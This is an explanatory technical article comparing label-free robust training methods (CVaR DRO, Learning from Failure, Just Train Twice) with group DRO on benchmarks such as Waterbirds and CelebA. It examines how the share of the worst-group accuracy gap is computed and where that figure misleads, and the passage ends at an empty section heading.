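# How far robust training without group labels closes the gap to group DRO with known labels

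## What is being compared, and how the gap is measured

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photo or an online comment, to one of a few classes. Engineers usually train it to make as few mistakes as possible on average, but a classifier with a good average can still be wrong much of the time on one kind of input. This tends to happen when the training data contain a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the class for most examples but does not determine it. For instance, most photos of ducks have water in them, so a classifier that relies on the water does well on ducks in ponds and badly on ducks in woods.

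The best-known remedy is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model to do well on whichever group of examples it currently handles worst. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and those labels cost money. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just Train Twice* that, for a classifier of toxic comments, annotators would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. Several methods therefore try to protect the worst-served group without group labels for training. Measuring how close they come to group DRO requires a definition of the groups, a fair baseline, and a record of where group labels were used.

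### Classes, attributes and groups

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for this purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake on one side, bamboo or broadleaf forest on the other. The class is the kind of bird, waterbird or landbird. The attribute, meaning a property of the example other than its class, is the background. A group is a combination of class and attribute, so there are four. In the training data 95 percent of the birds of each class appear on the matching background, which produces these counts:

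| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The minority groups are the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. Some papers attach these counts to the wrong groups. A table in Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, swaps both the classes and the backgrounds, listing 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) has the same swap. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, identify the group of 56 as waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues put waterbirds at 23 percent of the training examples, which fits 1,113 out of 4,795 but not the 3,682 implied by the swapped labels.

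Worst-group accuracy is the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst, and it can be far below the average. An ordinarily trained model from Liu and colleagues correctly classified 99.3 percent of landbirds on land, 96.3 percent of waterbirds on water, 73.3 percent of landbirds on water and 72.6 percent of waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 72.6 percent. Its average accuracy is 97.3 percent because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, and landbirds on land make up 73 percent of that data.

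Unlike in the training set, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, because a 95-to-5 split would have left too few minority examples for a stable estimate. They could do this only because they generated the images themselves. *AIM* (2025) describes both the usual dataset and a harder version in which bird and background match perfectly in training. In the harder version, both minority groups are empty in training and group labels add nothing to class labels, so results on the two versions are not comparable. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses the four-group design, with the same classes and attribute.

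Three more datasets recur in this literature.

CelebA contains 162,770 training photos of celebrities' faces, with hair color (blond or not) as the class and sex as the attribute. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 photos.

MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences in its training set. The class is whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". In the smallest group, which has 1,521 pairs, the second sentence follows from the first and contains one of these words.

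CivilComments contains online comments. The class is whether a comment is toxic, and the attribute is whether it mentions a demographic identity. In the coarse four-group version used to train group DRO, the smallest group is the 12,731 toxic comments that mention no identity.

The full training counts, from Idrissi and colleagues, are as follows.

| Dataset and class | Attribute value and count | Attribute value and count |
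|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond | female: 22,880 | male: 1,387 |
| CelebA, not blond | female: 71,629 | male: 66,874 |
| MultiNLI, contradiction | no negation: 57,498 | negation: 11,158 |
| MultiNLI, entailment | no negation: 67,376 | negation: 1,521 |
| MultiNLI, neutral | no negation: 66,630 | negation: 1,992 |
| CivilComments, not toxic | identity: 90,337 | no identity: 148,186 |
| CivilComments, toxic | identity: 17,784 | no identity: 12,731 |

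The classes are equally common in MultiNLI, so class balancing (giving every class the same total weight) changes nothing there. In CelebA, only 15 percent of the faces have blond hair, and in CivilComments, 11 percent of the comments are toxic.

On CivilComments, Liu and colleagues scored models on 16 overlapping groups, a toxic and a non-toxic one for each of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White. Group DRO is not designed for overlapping groups, so they trained it on the four coarse groups and tested it on the 16. It therefore optimizes a different score from the one researchers judge it by, and a rival can come close to it partly for that reason. The sizes of the training set and its groups also vary between versions of the dataset. The version in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has 148,304 training comments and a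 smallest group of 1,003.

### The two training objectives

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss over all n training examples, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here x is the input and y is its class. There are 3,498 landbirds on land but only 56 waterbirds on land, which make up about 1.2 percent of the terms in the sum. A model can get most of these waterbirds wrong with little effect on the sum.

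Group DRO first averages the loss within each group g, which has n_g members, and then minimizes the largest of these averages:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The size of a group no longer affects the objective. A group of 56 examples determines the objective's value if its average loss is the highest.

The maximum group loss is awkward to optimize with small batches of data, because the worst group may change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues replaced it with a weighted sum of the group losses, in which the weights q are non-negative and add up to one. Training updates the model to lower the sum and the weights to raise it. This problem has the same solution as the original, because the sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group.

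The group DRO algorithm starts with equal weights on all groups. At each step, it picks a group uniformly at random and draws an example from it. It multiplies that group's weight by exp(η·loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. Then it takes a gradient step on the model, scaled by the group's new weight.

If all four Waterbirds group weights are 0.25, η = 0.1, and the model's loss on a sampled image of a waterbird on land is 2.0, that group's weight becomes 0.25 × exp(0.2) = 0.305. Dividing each weight by their new sum, 1.055, gives 0.289 for waterbirds on land and 0.237 for each of the other groups. The model step on this image is about 16 percent larger than under equal weights. The changes multiply across updates, so ten such draws in a row at the same loss would bring the weight to 0.71. In practice, the loss falls as the model improves on the group,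 and the weight stops growing relative to the rest.

The algorithm draws each group with equal probability, as *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) spells out in its restatement, so images from small groups come up more often even before the weights have moved. A single image of a waterbird on land is drawn about 62 times as often as a single image of a landbird on land. Other implementations, such as *FAST-CAD* (2025), a framework for stroke diagnosis, update every group's weight at once from its current loss. This makes it easier to see that only differences in loss shift the weights, because if all groups have the same loss, every weight grows by the same factor and the rescaling cancels the change.

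Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO, which adjusts its group weights during training, with training that used fixed weights, sampling equally from every group. With fixed weights, worst-group accuracy reached 88.0 percent on Waterbirds and 83.3 on CelebA, not far below group DRO's 91.4 and 88.9. On MultiNLI, fixed weights gave 64.8 percent, worse than ERM's 66.4, while group DRO reached 77.7. Such a gap is possible in theory because neural networks have non-convex losses. When the loss is a convex function of the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), some fixed set of weights leads to a solution that is also optimal for group DRO. For non-convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues constructed a two-point example in which group DRO attains a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting ends at 1.0. Their proof that the group DRO algorithm converges also covers only the convex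 case.

### Why the oracle needs strong regularization

Studies compare methods that don't use group labels against group DRO with the true group labels, known in the literature as the oracle. A careless implementation of group DRO makes this a poor benchmark, because the networks in these studies, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, are large enough to fit every training example almost perfectly. Once the loss on each example is close to zero, so are the average loss and the worst group's loss, and the same model is near-optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Further training then changes almost nothing, because each group's weight is multiplied by about exp(η·0) = 1 and the gradients have vanished.

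The remaining gap is between training and test accuracy, and it is much larger for small groups. A network can memorize the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning to recognize new ones. Regularization, which is any technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data exactly, again forces the model to trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on another. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. The first was a strong ℓ2 penalty, which penalizes large parameter values. They raised it from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data, or after only one for the image models. Each cell below gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with ERM before the slash and group DRO after it.

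| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, to convergence | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |
| Best of a wider search | 63.7 / 91.4 | 47.8 / 88.9 | 66.4 / 77.7 |

On CelebA and MultiNLI, using group labels barely improved worst-group accuracy under standard settings. On Waterbirds, group DRO was already 17 points ahead of ERM with perfect training accuracy, although the paper describes the two methods as performing similarly in this regime. On the image datasets, regularization raised worst-group accuracy for group DRO and lowered it for ERM, because a model that can no longer fit every training example makes some errors, and ERM's fall mostly on the smallest group.

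Two studies can both compare their methods with group DRO using true labels and still have different baselines, because one may adjust for group size and the other may not. Even with a strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points on the smallest Waterbirds group and by 1.0 on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group, and chose C on validation data. At their best setting of C = 2, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the algorithm gives the small group more weight than it would based on training loss alone. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 percent on CelebA.

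### Three levels of access to group labels

During training, the algorithm can use group labels to decide which examples to emphasize. During validation, researchers can use them to compute worst-group accuracy for model selection (choosing hyperparameters and when to stop training). Yang and colleagues ran their comparisons at three levels of access to these labels.

| Group labels in | What they allow | Name |
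|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | Group DRO, and selection by worst-group accuracy | Oracle |
| Validation only | Selection by worst-group accuracy | Label-free method |
| Neither | Selection by average accuracy, class accuracies or similar | Fully label-free |

The middle level covers most of the methods presented as working without group labels, including JTT (Liu and colleagues). Someone still has to identify the spurious attribute and annotate it, though only on a smaller set. The Waterbirds validation set also lacks the training set's skew, and Sagawa and colleagues warned that tuning for worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

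Some methods go further and fit part of the model to the labeled validation examples. DFR, for example, uses them to retrain the network's last layer. *ExMap* (2024) puts DFR in the same category as JTT, for methods that use group labels only in validation, and notes elsewhere that access to those labels gives DFR an advantage. The category shows which data had group labels but not how each method used them.

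A row labeled "group DRO" in a results table is not necessarily the oracle with known group labels. In the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, methods that need groups use classes instead when the training data has no group labels. Their group DRO results at the lowest level of label access therefore come from an algorithm that minimizes the loss on the worst class.

Group labels can also be partial or wrong. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) studies training sets where only some examples have group labels, and accuracy on minority groups rose as the labeled portion grew. Sagawa and colleagues tested inexact labels on CelebA by replacing sex with "wearing lipstick" and adding four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9 percent on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7 percent with the correct attribute and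 37.8 percent for ERM. Group DRO thus kept part of its advantage over ERM with only an approximate attribute, which gives some reason to expect that methods without labels can recover part of it.

### The share of the gap closed

A single number summarizes how much of the advantage a method recovers. With A for worst-group accuracy,

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{ERM}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{ERM}}}$$

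A share of 0 means the method performs the same as ERM, and a share of 1, or 100 percent, means it matches the oracle. Liu and colleagues called group DRO an upper bound on what one might expect without group labels for the training data. A method can still exceed 100 percent, because group DRO minimizes a training loss and the share is computed from test accuracy. The share is negative if the method does worse than ERM.

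The share of the gap a method closes depends heavily on the ERM baseline. A hypothetical method that reaches 80 percent on Waterbirds closes 92 percent of the gap between the early-stopped models of Sagawa and colleagues (6.7 percent for ERM, 86.0 for group DRO), but only 59 percent of the gap between the models from their wider search (63.7 and 91.4). A fair figure requires an ERM baseline tuned as much as the method, with the same access to labels.

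A strong baseline brings a different problem, because the denominator shrinks. Two invented cases start from the same share:

| | ERM | Method | Oracle | Share | Share if ERM scores 1 point higher | Share if the oracle scores 1 point lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 60 | 75 | 80 | 75% | 74% | 79% |
| Narrow gap | 85 | 86.5 | 87 | 75% | 50% | 150% |

A new random seed can easily change a score by one point. That hardly matters when the gap is 20 points wide, but when the gap is 2 points wide, a one-point gain takes a method from recovering half of the gap to matching the oracle. If the oracle scored two points lower, the share recovered would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero.

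More generally, suppose each of the three accuracies has an independent random error with standard deviation s, and let d be the width of the gap and S the share. The standard deviation of the share is then roughly (s/d)·√(1 + S² + (1−S)²), as long as s is small compared with d. With s = 1 and S = 0.75, this is about 6 percentage points for the wide gap and 64 for the narrow one, where the approximation is starting to fail.

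The gap between ERM and group DRO can be narrow in practice. Idrissi and colleagues ran both on Waterbirds with five seeds per setting. ERM reached 85.5 percent (standard deviation 1.0) and group DRO reached 87.1 percent (standard deviation 3.4). The 1.6-point gap is less than half of group DRO's standard deviation, so the share of the gap closed by another method would carry almost no information. Reporting the two accuracies with their error bars is more useful in this case.

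Averaging shares over datasets can hide the problem. Suppose the share is 75 percent on one dataset, which has the wide gap above, and 150 percent on another, which has the narrow gap and the unlucky oracle. The mean is 112.5 percent, which makes the method look better than the oracle. Dividing the total points gained by the total points available gives 16.5 out of 21, or 79 percent.

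## The Just Train Twice experiments and the claim of 75 percent

In 2021, Liu and colleagues compared three label-free methods with ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They reported that their own method, Just Train Twice (JTT), closed 75 percent of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average, while CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure (LfF) closed much less. The 75 percent figure is now out of date, because Idrissi and colleagues later reran JTT against a better-tuned ERM and found almost no difference between them (74.1 and 73.5 percent worst-group accuracy on average). The original experiments still matter because Liu and colleagues examined which training examples JTT emphasized, and their figures suggest that much of the gain came from giving more weight to rare classes.

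All three methods treat a high loss on a training example as a sign that the example may belong to a group the model handles badly. CVaR DRO uses the current loss of the model being trained, LfF compares the losses of two models trained together, and JTT uses the errors of an earlier model.

### CVaR DRO

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a measure from finance, the average of the worst outcomes. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss:

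$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1$$

The weights q resemble those of group DRO, except that each example has its own. Without the cap of 1/(αn), all the weight would go to the example with the highest loss. With ten examples and α = 0.2, the cap is 0.5, so the two examples with the highest losses get half the weight each. If their losses are 3 and 2, the objective is 2.5, and the other eight examples don't affect it.

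The objective has an equivalent form with a threshold η in place of the weights:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta} \; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) - \eta\big)$$

Only examples with a loss above η contribute to the sum. In the example with ten losses, if the third-highest is 1, any η between 1 and 2 gives a value of 2.5.

CVaR DRO minimizes an upper bound on the average loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, including groups that nobody has identified. Putting equal weight on a group's members and zero on everyone else satisfies the cap, so the maximum over q is at least as high as that group's average loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove this bound in *DORO*, with α set to the smallest group's share of the data, about 0.012 on Waterbirds.

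In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) draw a random batch at each step and take a gradient step on the examples in it with the highest losses, because searching the whole training set every time would be slow. For convex losses, they show that this underestimates the true objective by an amount that shrinks like 1/√(αb), where b is the batch size. Liu and colleagues adapted their code. Their best setting on CelebA was α = 0.00852 with batches of 128 photos, which makes αb about 1.09. At that value, over 90 percent of the weight at each step falls on a single photo, and the error bound is too loose to guarantee much.

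### Learning from Failure

LfF builds on the observation that networks learn easier attributes first. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on handwritten digits, colored so that the color matched the digit in 99 percent of the images. A network trained to recognize the digit scored 50.3 percent on a test set with evenly mixed colors, compared with 96.4 percent for a network whose training data had no such correlation. When the network was trained to recognize the color instead, the correlation made almost no difference (99.97 percent against 100). A spurious attribute thus lowered accuracy only when it was easier to learn than the class. In those cases, the loss on images that fit the correlation quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on the others rose before it fell.

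LfF exploits this by training a biased model and a debiased model side by side. The biased model minimizes a generalized cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class and q, a number between 0 and 1, is a hyperparameter (unrelated to the weights above). As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, an image with p = 0.81 keeps 90 percent of its ordinary gradient, and an image with p = 0.04 keeps 20 percent. The biased model therefore learns mostly from images it already classifies well, which early in training are the ones that fit the spurious correlation.

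The debiased model uses ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but each example gets the weight

$$W = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{biased}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{biased}} + \text{CE}_{\text{debiased}}}$$

If the biased model has a loss of 3 on an image and the debiased model has a loss of 1, the weight is 0.75. If their losses are 0.1 and 0.4, the weight is 0.2. Each batch updates both models, so an image's weight keeps changing until training ends.

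The special loss was necessary. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy on the colored digits fell from 74.0 percent to 49.9 percent, no better than ERM. A biased model trained this way had also partly learned the digits, so its errors were a less useful guide.

On CelebA, LfF came close to group DRO in the original experiments. Accuracy averaged over the two groups that break the correlation (blond men and non-blond women) was 52.5 percent for ERM, 81.2 percent for LfF and 83.4 percent for group DRO, so LfF closed 93 percent of the gap between ERM and group DRO. A high average is easier to achieve than high worst-group accuracy, because a good result on one group can offset a poor one on the other.

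### Just Train Twice

JTT replaces the two simultaneous models with two ordinary training runs:

1. Train an identification model with ERM for a limited number of passes through the data, T.
2. Collect the error set E, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Train a final model on data in which each example from E appears λ times and every other example appears once.

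The final model minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The identification model has to stop training early because a network that fits all its training data makes no errors, which leaves E empty and makes JTT the same as ERM. JTT is also the same as ERM when λ = 1. The best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 on CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 on both text datasets. When Liu and colleagues varied T between 20 and 100 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high only from about 40 to 60.

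### The 2021 comparison

Liu and colleagues used the same network for every method on a given dataset and tuned every method with group labels on the validation data. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reran JTT on four datasets. When models were chosen by overall validation accuracy instead, JTT did no better than ERM except on a simple digit task.

Each cell below gives worst-group test accuracy before the slash and average test accuracy after it, in percent.

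| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | LfF | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 / 97.3 | 75.9 / 96.0 | 78.0 / 91.2 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.2 / 95.6 | 64.4 / 82.5 | 77.2 / 85.1 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 / 82.4 | 68.0 / 82.0 | 70.2 / 80.8 | 72.6 / 78.6 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 / 92.6 | 60.5 / 92.5 | 58.8 / 92.5 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

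On Waterbirds, JTT gained 86.7 − 72.6 = 14.1 points over ERM, and group DRO gained 91.4 − 72.6 = 18.8 points. JTT's share of the gap closed is therefore 14.1/18.8, or 75 percent. The same calculation for the other methods and datasets gives these shares:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 18% | 41% | 1% | 25% | 21% |
| LfF | 29% | 72% | 23% | 11% | 34% |
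| JTT | 75% | 81% | 48% | 95% | 75% |
| Width of the gap, in points | 18.8 | 41.7 | 9.8 | 12.5 | 20.7 |

The claim of 75 percent is the mean of four quite different shares. Dividing the total points gained by the total available gives a similar figure for JTT, 78 percent (64.6 out of 82.8). For LfF, it gives 47 percent instead of 34, because half of the available points are on CelebA, where LfF did best. The results table has no standard deviations. This is a particular problem on MultiNLI, where a one-point change in JTT's accuracy changes its share by 10 percentage points.

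JTT's gains came with lower average accuracy. Across the four datasets, its average accuracy was below that of the best method on each dataset by a mean of 4.2 points, compared with 2.8 points for group DRO. On CelebA, JTT trailed group DRO by 7.8 points in worst-group accuracy and 4.9 points in average accuracy.

The oracle also differed between datasets. For Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, Liu and colleagues copied the group DRO results of Sagawa and colleagues, which include the adjustment for group size. On CivilComments, they trained group DRO themselves without that adjustment, which may have weakened the oracle. If group DRO scored one point higher there, JTT's share would fall from 95 to 88 percent. Their use of coarse groups for training seems to matter less, since *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes this version of CivilComments, reports similar results for group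 DRO with 512 groups, one for each combination of class and identities mentioned.

### What was in the error set

Group labels exist for all four training sets, so Liu and colleagues could check afterwards which examples JTT had emphasized. In each dataset, they took the group with the lowest ERM test accuracy and measured recall (the share of that group in the error set) and precision (the share of the error set from that group).

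| Dataset | Worst group under ERM | Share of training data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | blond men | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | neutral pairs with negation | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | toxic comments that mention Christians | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% |

Recall was high on three of the datasets. Precision was low on all of them, but the worst group was still far more common in the error set than in the training data. Low precision may do little harm, because giving extra weight to an example the model already classifies correctly barely changes the model. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) makes this argument for a different way of finding minority examples on Waterbirds. That method flagged about twice as many images as the minority groups contain, and worst-group accuracy still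 rose from 57.3 to 80.8 percent. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single random seed on one dataset.

The rest of the error set helps to explain JTT's success. Liu and colleagues calculated each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and these made up 19.1 percent of it, so it had about 257 images in all. The enrichment figures and the upweighting factor of 100 then give the approximate makeup of the error set and of the data on which the final model trained:

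| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Images in error set | Share of original data | Share of final data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.97 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 73% | 13% |

More than half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, a group in which the spurious correlation holds. Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance. Only 23 percent of the training images are waterbirds, so a briefly trained model misses many of them on either background. Upweighting raised waterbirds from 23 to about 64 percent of the images and made the background much less predictive of the type of bird. In the original data, 95 percent of waterbirds and 5 percent of landbirds appeared on water. After upweighting, roughly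 75 percent of waterbirds and 64 percent of landbirds did.

On CelebA, the error set had about 14,000 photos, roughly three quarters of them of blond women. By the same arithmetic, upweighting these photos by a factor of 50 raises the share of blond faces from 15 percent to about 72 percent. Sex remains a strong clue to hair color, since men make up about 11 percent of the blond faces and 68 percent of the others, compared with 6 and 48 percent before upweighting. JTT's largest gain in points thus came on a dataset where it greatly changed the class balance but did little to weaken the spurious correlation.

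Several tests on Waterbirds support the view that the rare class matters. When Liu and colleagues removed all waterbirds on water from the error set, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.7 percent. When they instead replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86.0 percent. The particular images JTT selected hardly mattered, as long as the number from each group stayed the same.

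In another replacement test, Liu and colleagues divided the images by whether bird and background matched, regardless of class, and replaced the matching images in the error set with random matching images. This time, worst-group accuracy dropped significantly. About 97 percent of the matching images in the original error set were waterbirds, compared with only 23 percent of all matching images. The replacement therefore removed most of the extra weight on the rare class, which the swap test had preserved. Liu and colleagues mention this change in class balance as one possible explanation for the drop.

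Just Train Twice also reports a baseline that uses the true group labels to upweight exactly the examples that break the spurious correlation. It reached 75.9 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 57.2 percent on CelebA, well below JTT's 86.7 and 81.1. On CelebA, these examples include all 71,629 women who aren't blond, the largest group in the dataset, so the baseline puts most of its extra weight on the more common class, not blond.

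MultiNLI has no rare class to upweight, and JTT closed the smallest share of the gap there. The worst group's share of the error set was only 2.2 times its share of the training data. The error set's recall and precision for that group imply that it contained about 29 percent of all training pairs, so JTT also upweighted many examples outside the groups with low accuracy.

### Why CVaR DRO lagged behind

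CVaR DRO and JTT both emphasize examples with high loss, but CVaR DRO selects them again at every step. Liu and colleagues tracked the highest-loss examples during training on Waterbirds, with α = 0.2. At times these included as little as 20 percent of the waterbirds on land, while JTT's error set always contained nearly 90 percent. They also report that waterbirds on land made up between 1 and 10 percent of the highest-loss examples. The upper figure cannot be right for the whole training set, because a fifth of it is 959 images, and even all 56 waterbirds on land would make up only 5.8 percent of those.

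On CelebA, CVaR DRO's highest-loss photos had a slightly higher proportion of blond men than JTT's error set. But α was so small that there were only about 1,390 of these photos, and they included 13 percent of the blond men, compared with 95 percent for JTT. On MultiNLI, the worst group received less and less weight as training went on, which is consistent with CVaR DRO closing only a tiny share of the gap there.

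To test whether the constant reselection was the cause, Liu and colleagues modified JTT. They built the first error set as usual, then replaced it every K passes with the final model's current errors, and retuned the hyperparameters for each K. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was as follows.

| Passes between updates of the error set | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% |
| 20 | 72.1% |
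| 30 | 86.8% |
| 50 | 88.6% |
| No updates (standard JTT) | 86.7% |

Frequent updates to the error set were clearly harmful, probably because examples drop out of the set as soon as the model gets them right. They then lose their extra weight, and the model can forget them again. But updating every 30 passes made no difference, and updating every 50 passes gave a better result than standard JTT. Liu and colleagues therefore went further than their results support when they concluded that keeping the error set fixed appears to be critical on Waterbirds.

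CVaR DRO also has trouble with noisy data, because mislabeled examples have high losses too and the objective treats them like members of a neglected group. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, argue that a worst case over all subsets of examples is often too conservative, because a subset can have a high observed loss purely by chance. They propose using the expected loss for each input, which averages out label noise. Estimating this requires either several labels per input or an assumption that the expected loss changes smoothly between similar inputs.

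Zhai and colleagues tested the effect of outliers directly. In their runs, CVaR DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 53.9 to 66.4 percent but left it at 63.9 percent on CivilComments, against 64.6 for ERM. Liu and colleagues used different groups, and a larger network on CelebA, but found a similar pattern. CVaR DRO was also unstable. During a CelebA run, its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 21.5 points across passes through the data, compared with 8.6 for ERM. Their method, DORO, discards a small fraction of the highest losses in each batch and applies CVaR DRO to the rest. It reached 72.2 percent on CelebA and 68.0 on CivilComments. The gains suggest that outliers were part of the problem, although some of the intervals around these figures overlap.

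JTT doesn't filter out mislabeled examples either, and an early-stopped model will put many of them into the error set. But JTT still trains on all the other examples at their normal weight, whereas CVaR DRO uses only the fraction with the highest loss.

CVaR DRO also has a problem when it counts errors instead of losses. Suppose a model misclassifies a fraction e of the training data, and e is smaller than α. The worst fraction α then contains every error, so its error rate is e/α. Because α is fixed, minimizing e/α is the same as minimizing e, and CVaR DRO gives the same solution as ERM. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) establishes this kind of result for a family of related DRO objectives. Real training uses a smooth loss instead of error counts, so the two methods may not give exactly the same solution, but the argument shows that CVaR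 DRO may add little protection.

One response is to restrict which subsets count as a possible worst case. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) considers only subsets that a simple function can pick out, assuming that real groups can be described simply and random noise cannot. On CivilComments, this method had significantly better worst-group accuracy than CVaR DRO.

Reweighting also has a general limit in large networks. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies any method that assigns fixed or changing weights to training examples. For a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss, each gradient step is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, such steps can reach only one solution that fits all the data from a given starting point. The weights change the path to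 that solution but not the solution, so a method that drives the training error to zero reaches the same solution as ERM. The proof extends to very wide networks. This limit applies to JTT, group DRO and CVaR DRO alike, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it helps explain why JTT, like group DRO, did best on Waterbirds with a strong ℓ2 penalty.

### Class balance on CivilComments

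JTT came closest to group DRO on CivilComments, where it closed 95 percent of the gap. But Liu and colleagues note that simple label balancing, also called class balancing, reaches worst-group accuracy comparable to group DRO's on this dataset, so matching group DRO there does not require finding any minority groups.

The error set shows why JTT and class balancing would give similar results. Toxic comments that mention Christians had a recall of 96.9 percent and an enrichment of 8.58, which implies that the error set contained 96.9/8.58 = 11.3 percent of the training data, the same share that toxic comments make up. Enrichment was between 8.48 and 8.58 for all eight toxic groups and below 0.1 for all eight non-toxic ones. The identification model had evidently labeled very few comments as toxic after its two passes, so its errors were nearly the whole toxic class.

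An upweighting factor of 6 raises toxic comments from 11 percent to about 42 percent of the final model's training data, close to the 50 percent that class balancing would give. On this dataset, JTT therefore did roughly what class balancing does, but required training a second model and tuning two more hyperparameters. Without CivilComments, the mean share of the gap that JTT closes falls from 75 to 68 percent.

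## The rerun with class balancing and tuned baselines

If JTT works largely by giving more weight to the rare class, class balancing should do about as well with a single training run and no error set. Idrissi and colleagues tested this on the same four datasets. They retrained ERM, JTT and group DRO, added four simple balancing methods, and gave each method the same number of tuning attempts. Based on their average accuracies, JTT closed about 9 percent of the gap between ERM and group DRO, and the better of the two class-balancing methods closed about 39 percent. Both figures use a much stronger ERM baseline than the one in *Just Train Twice*, especially on CelebA.

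### Four ways to balance the data

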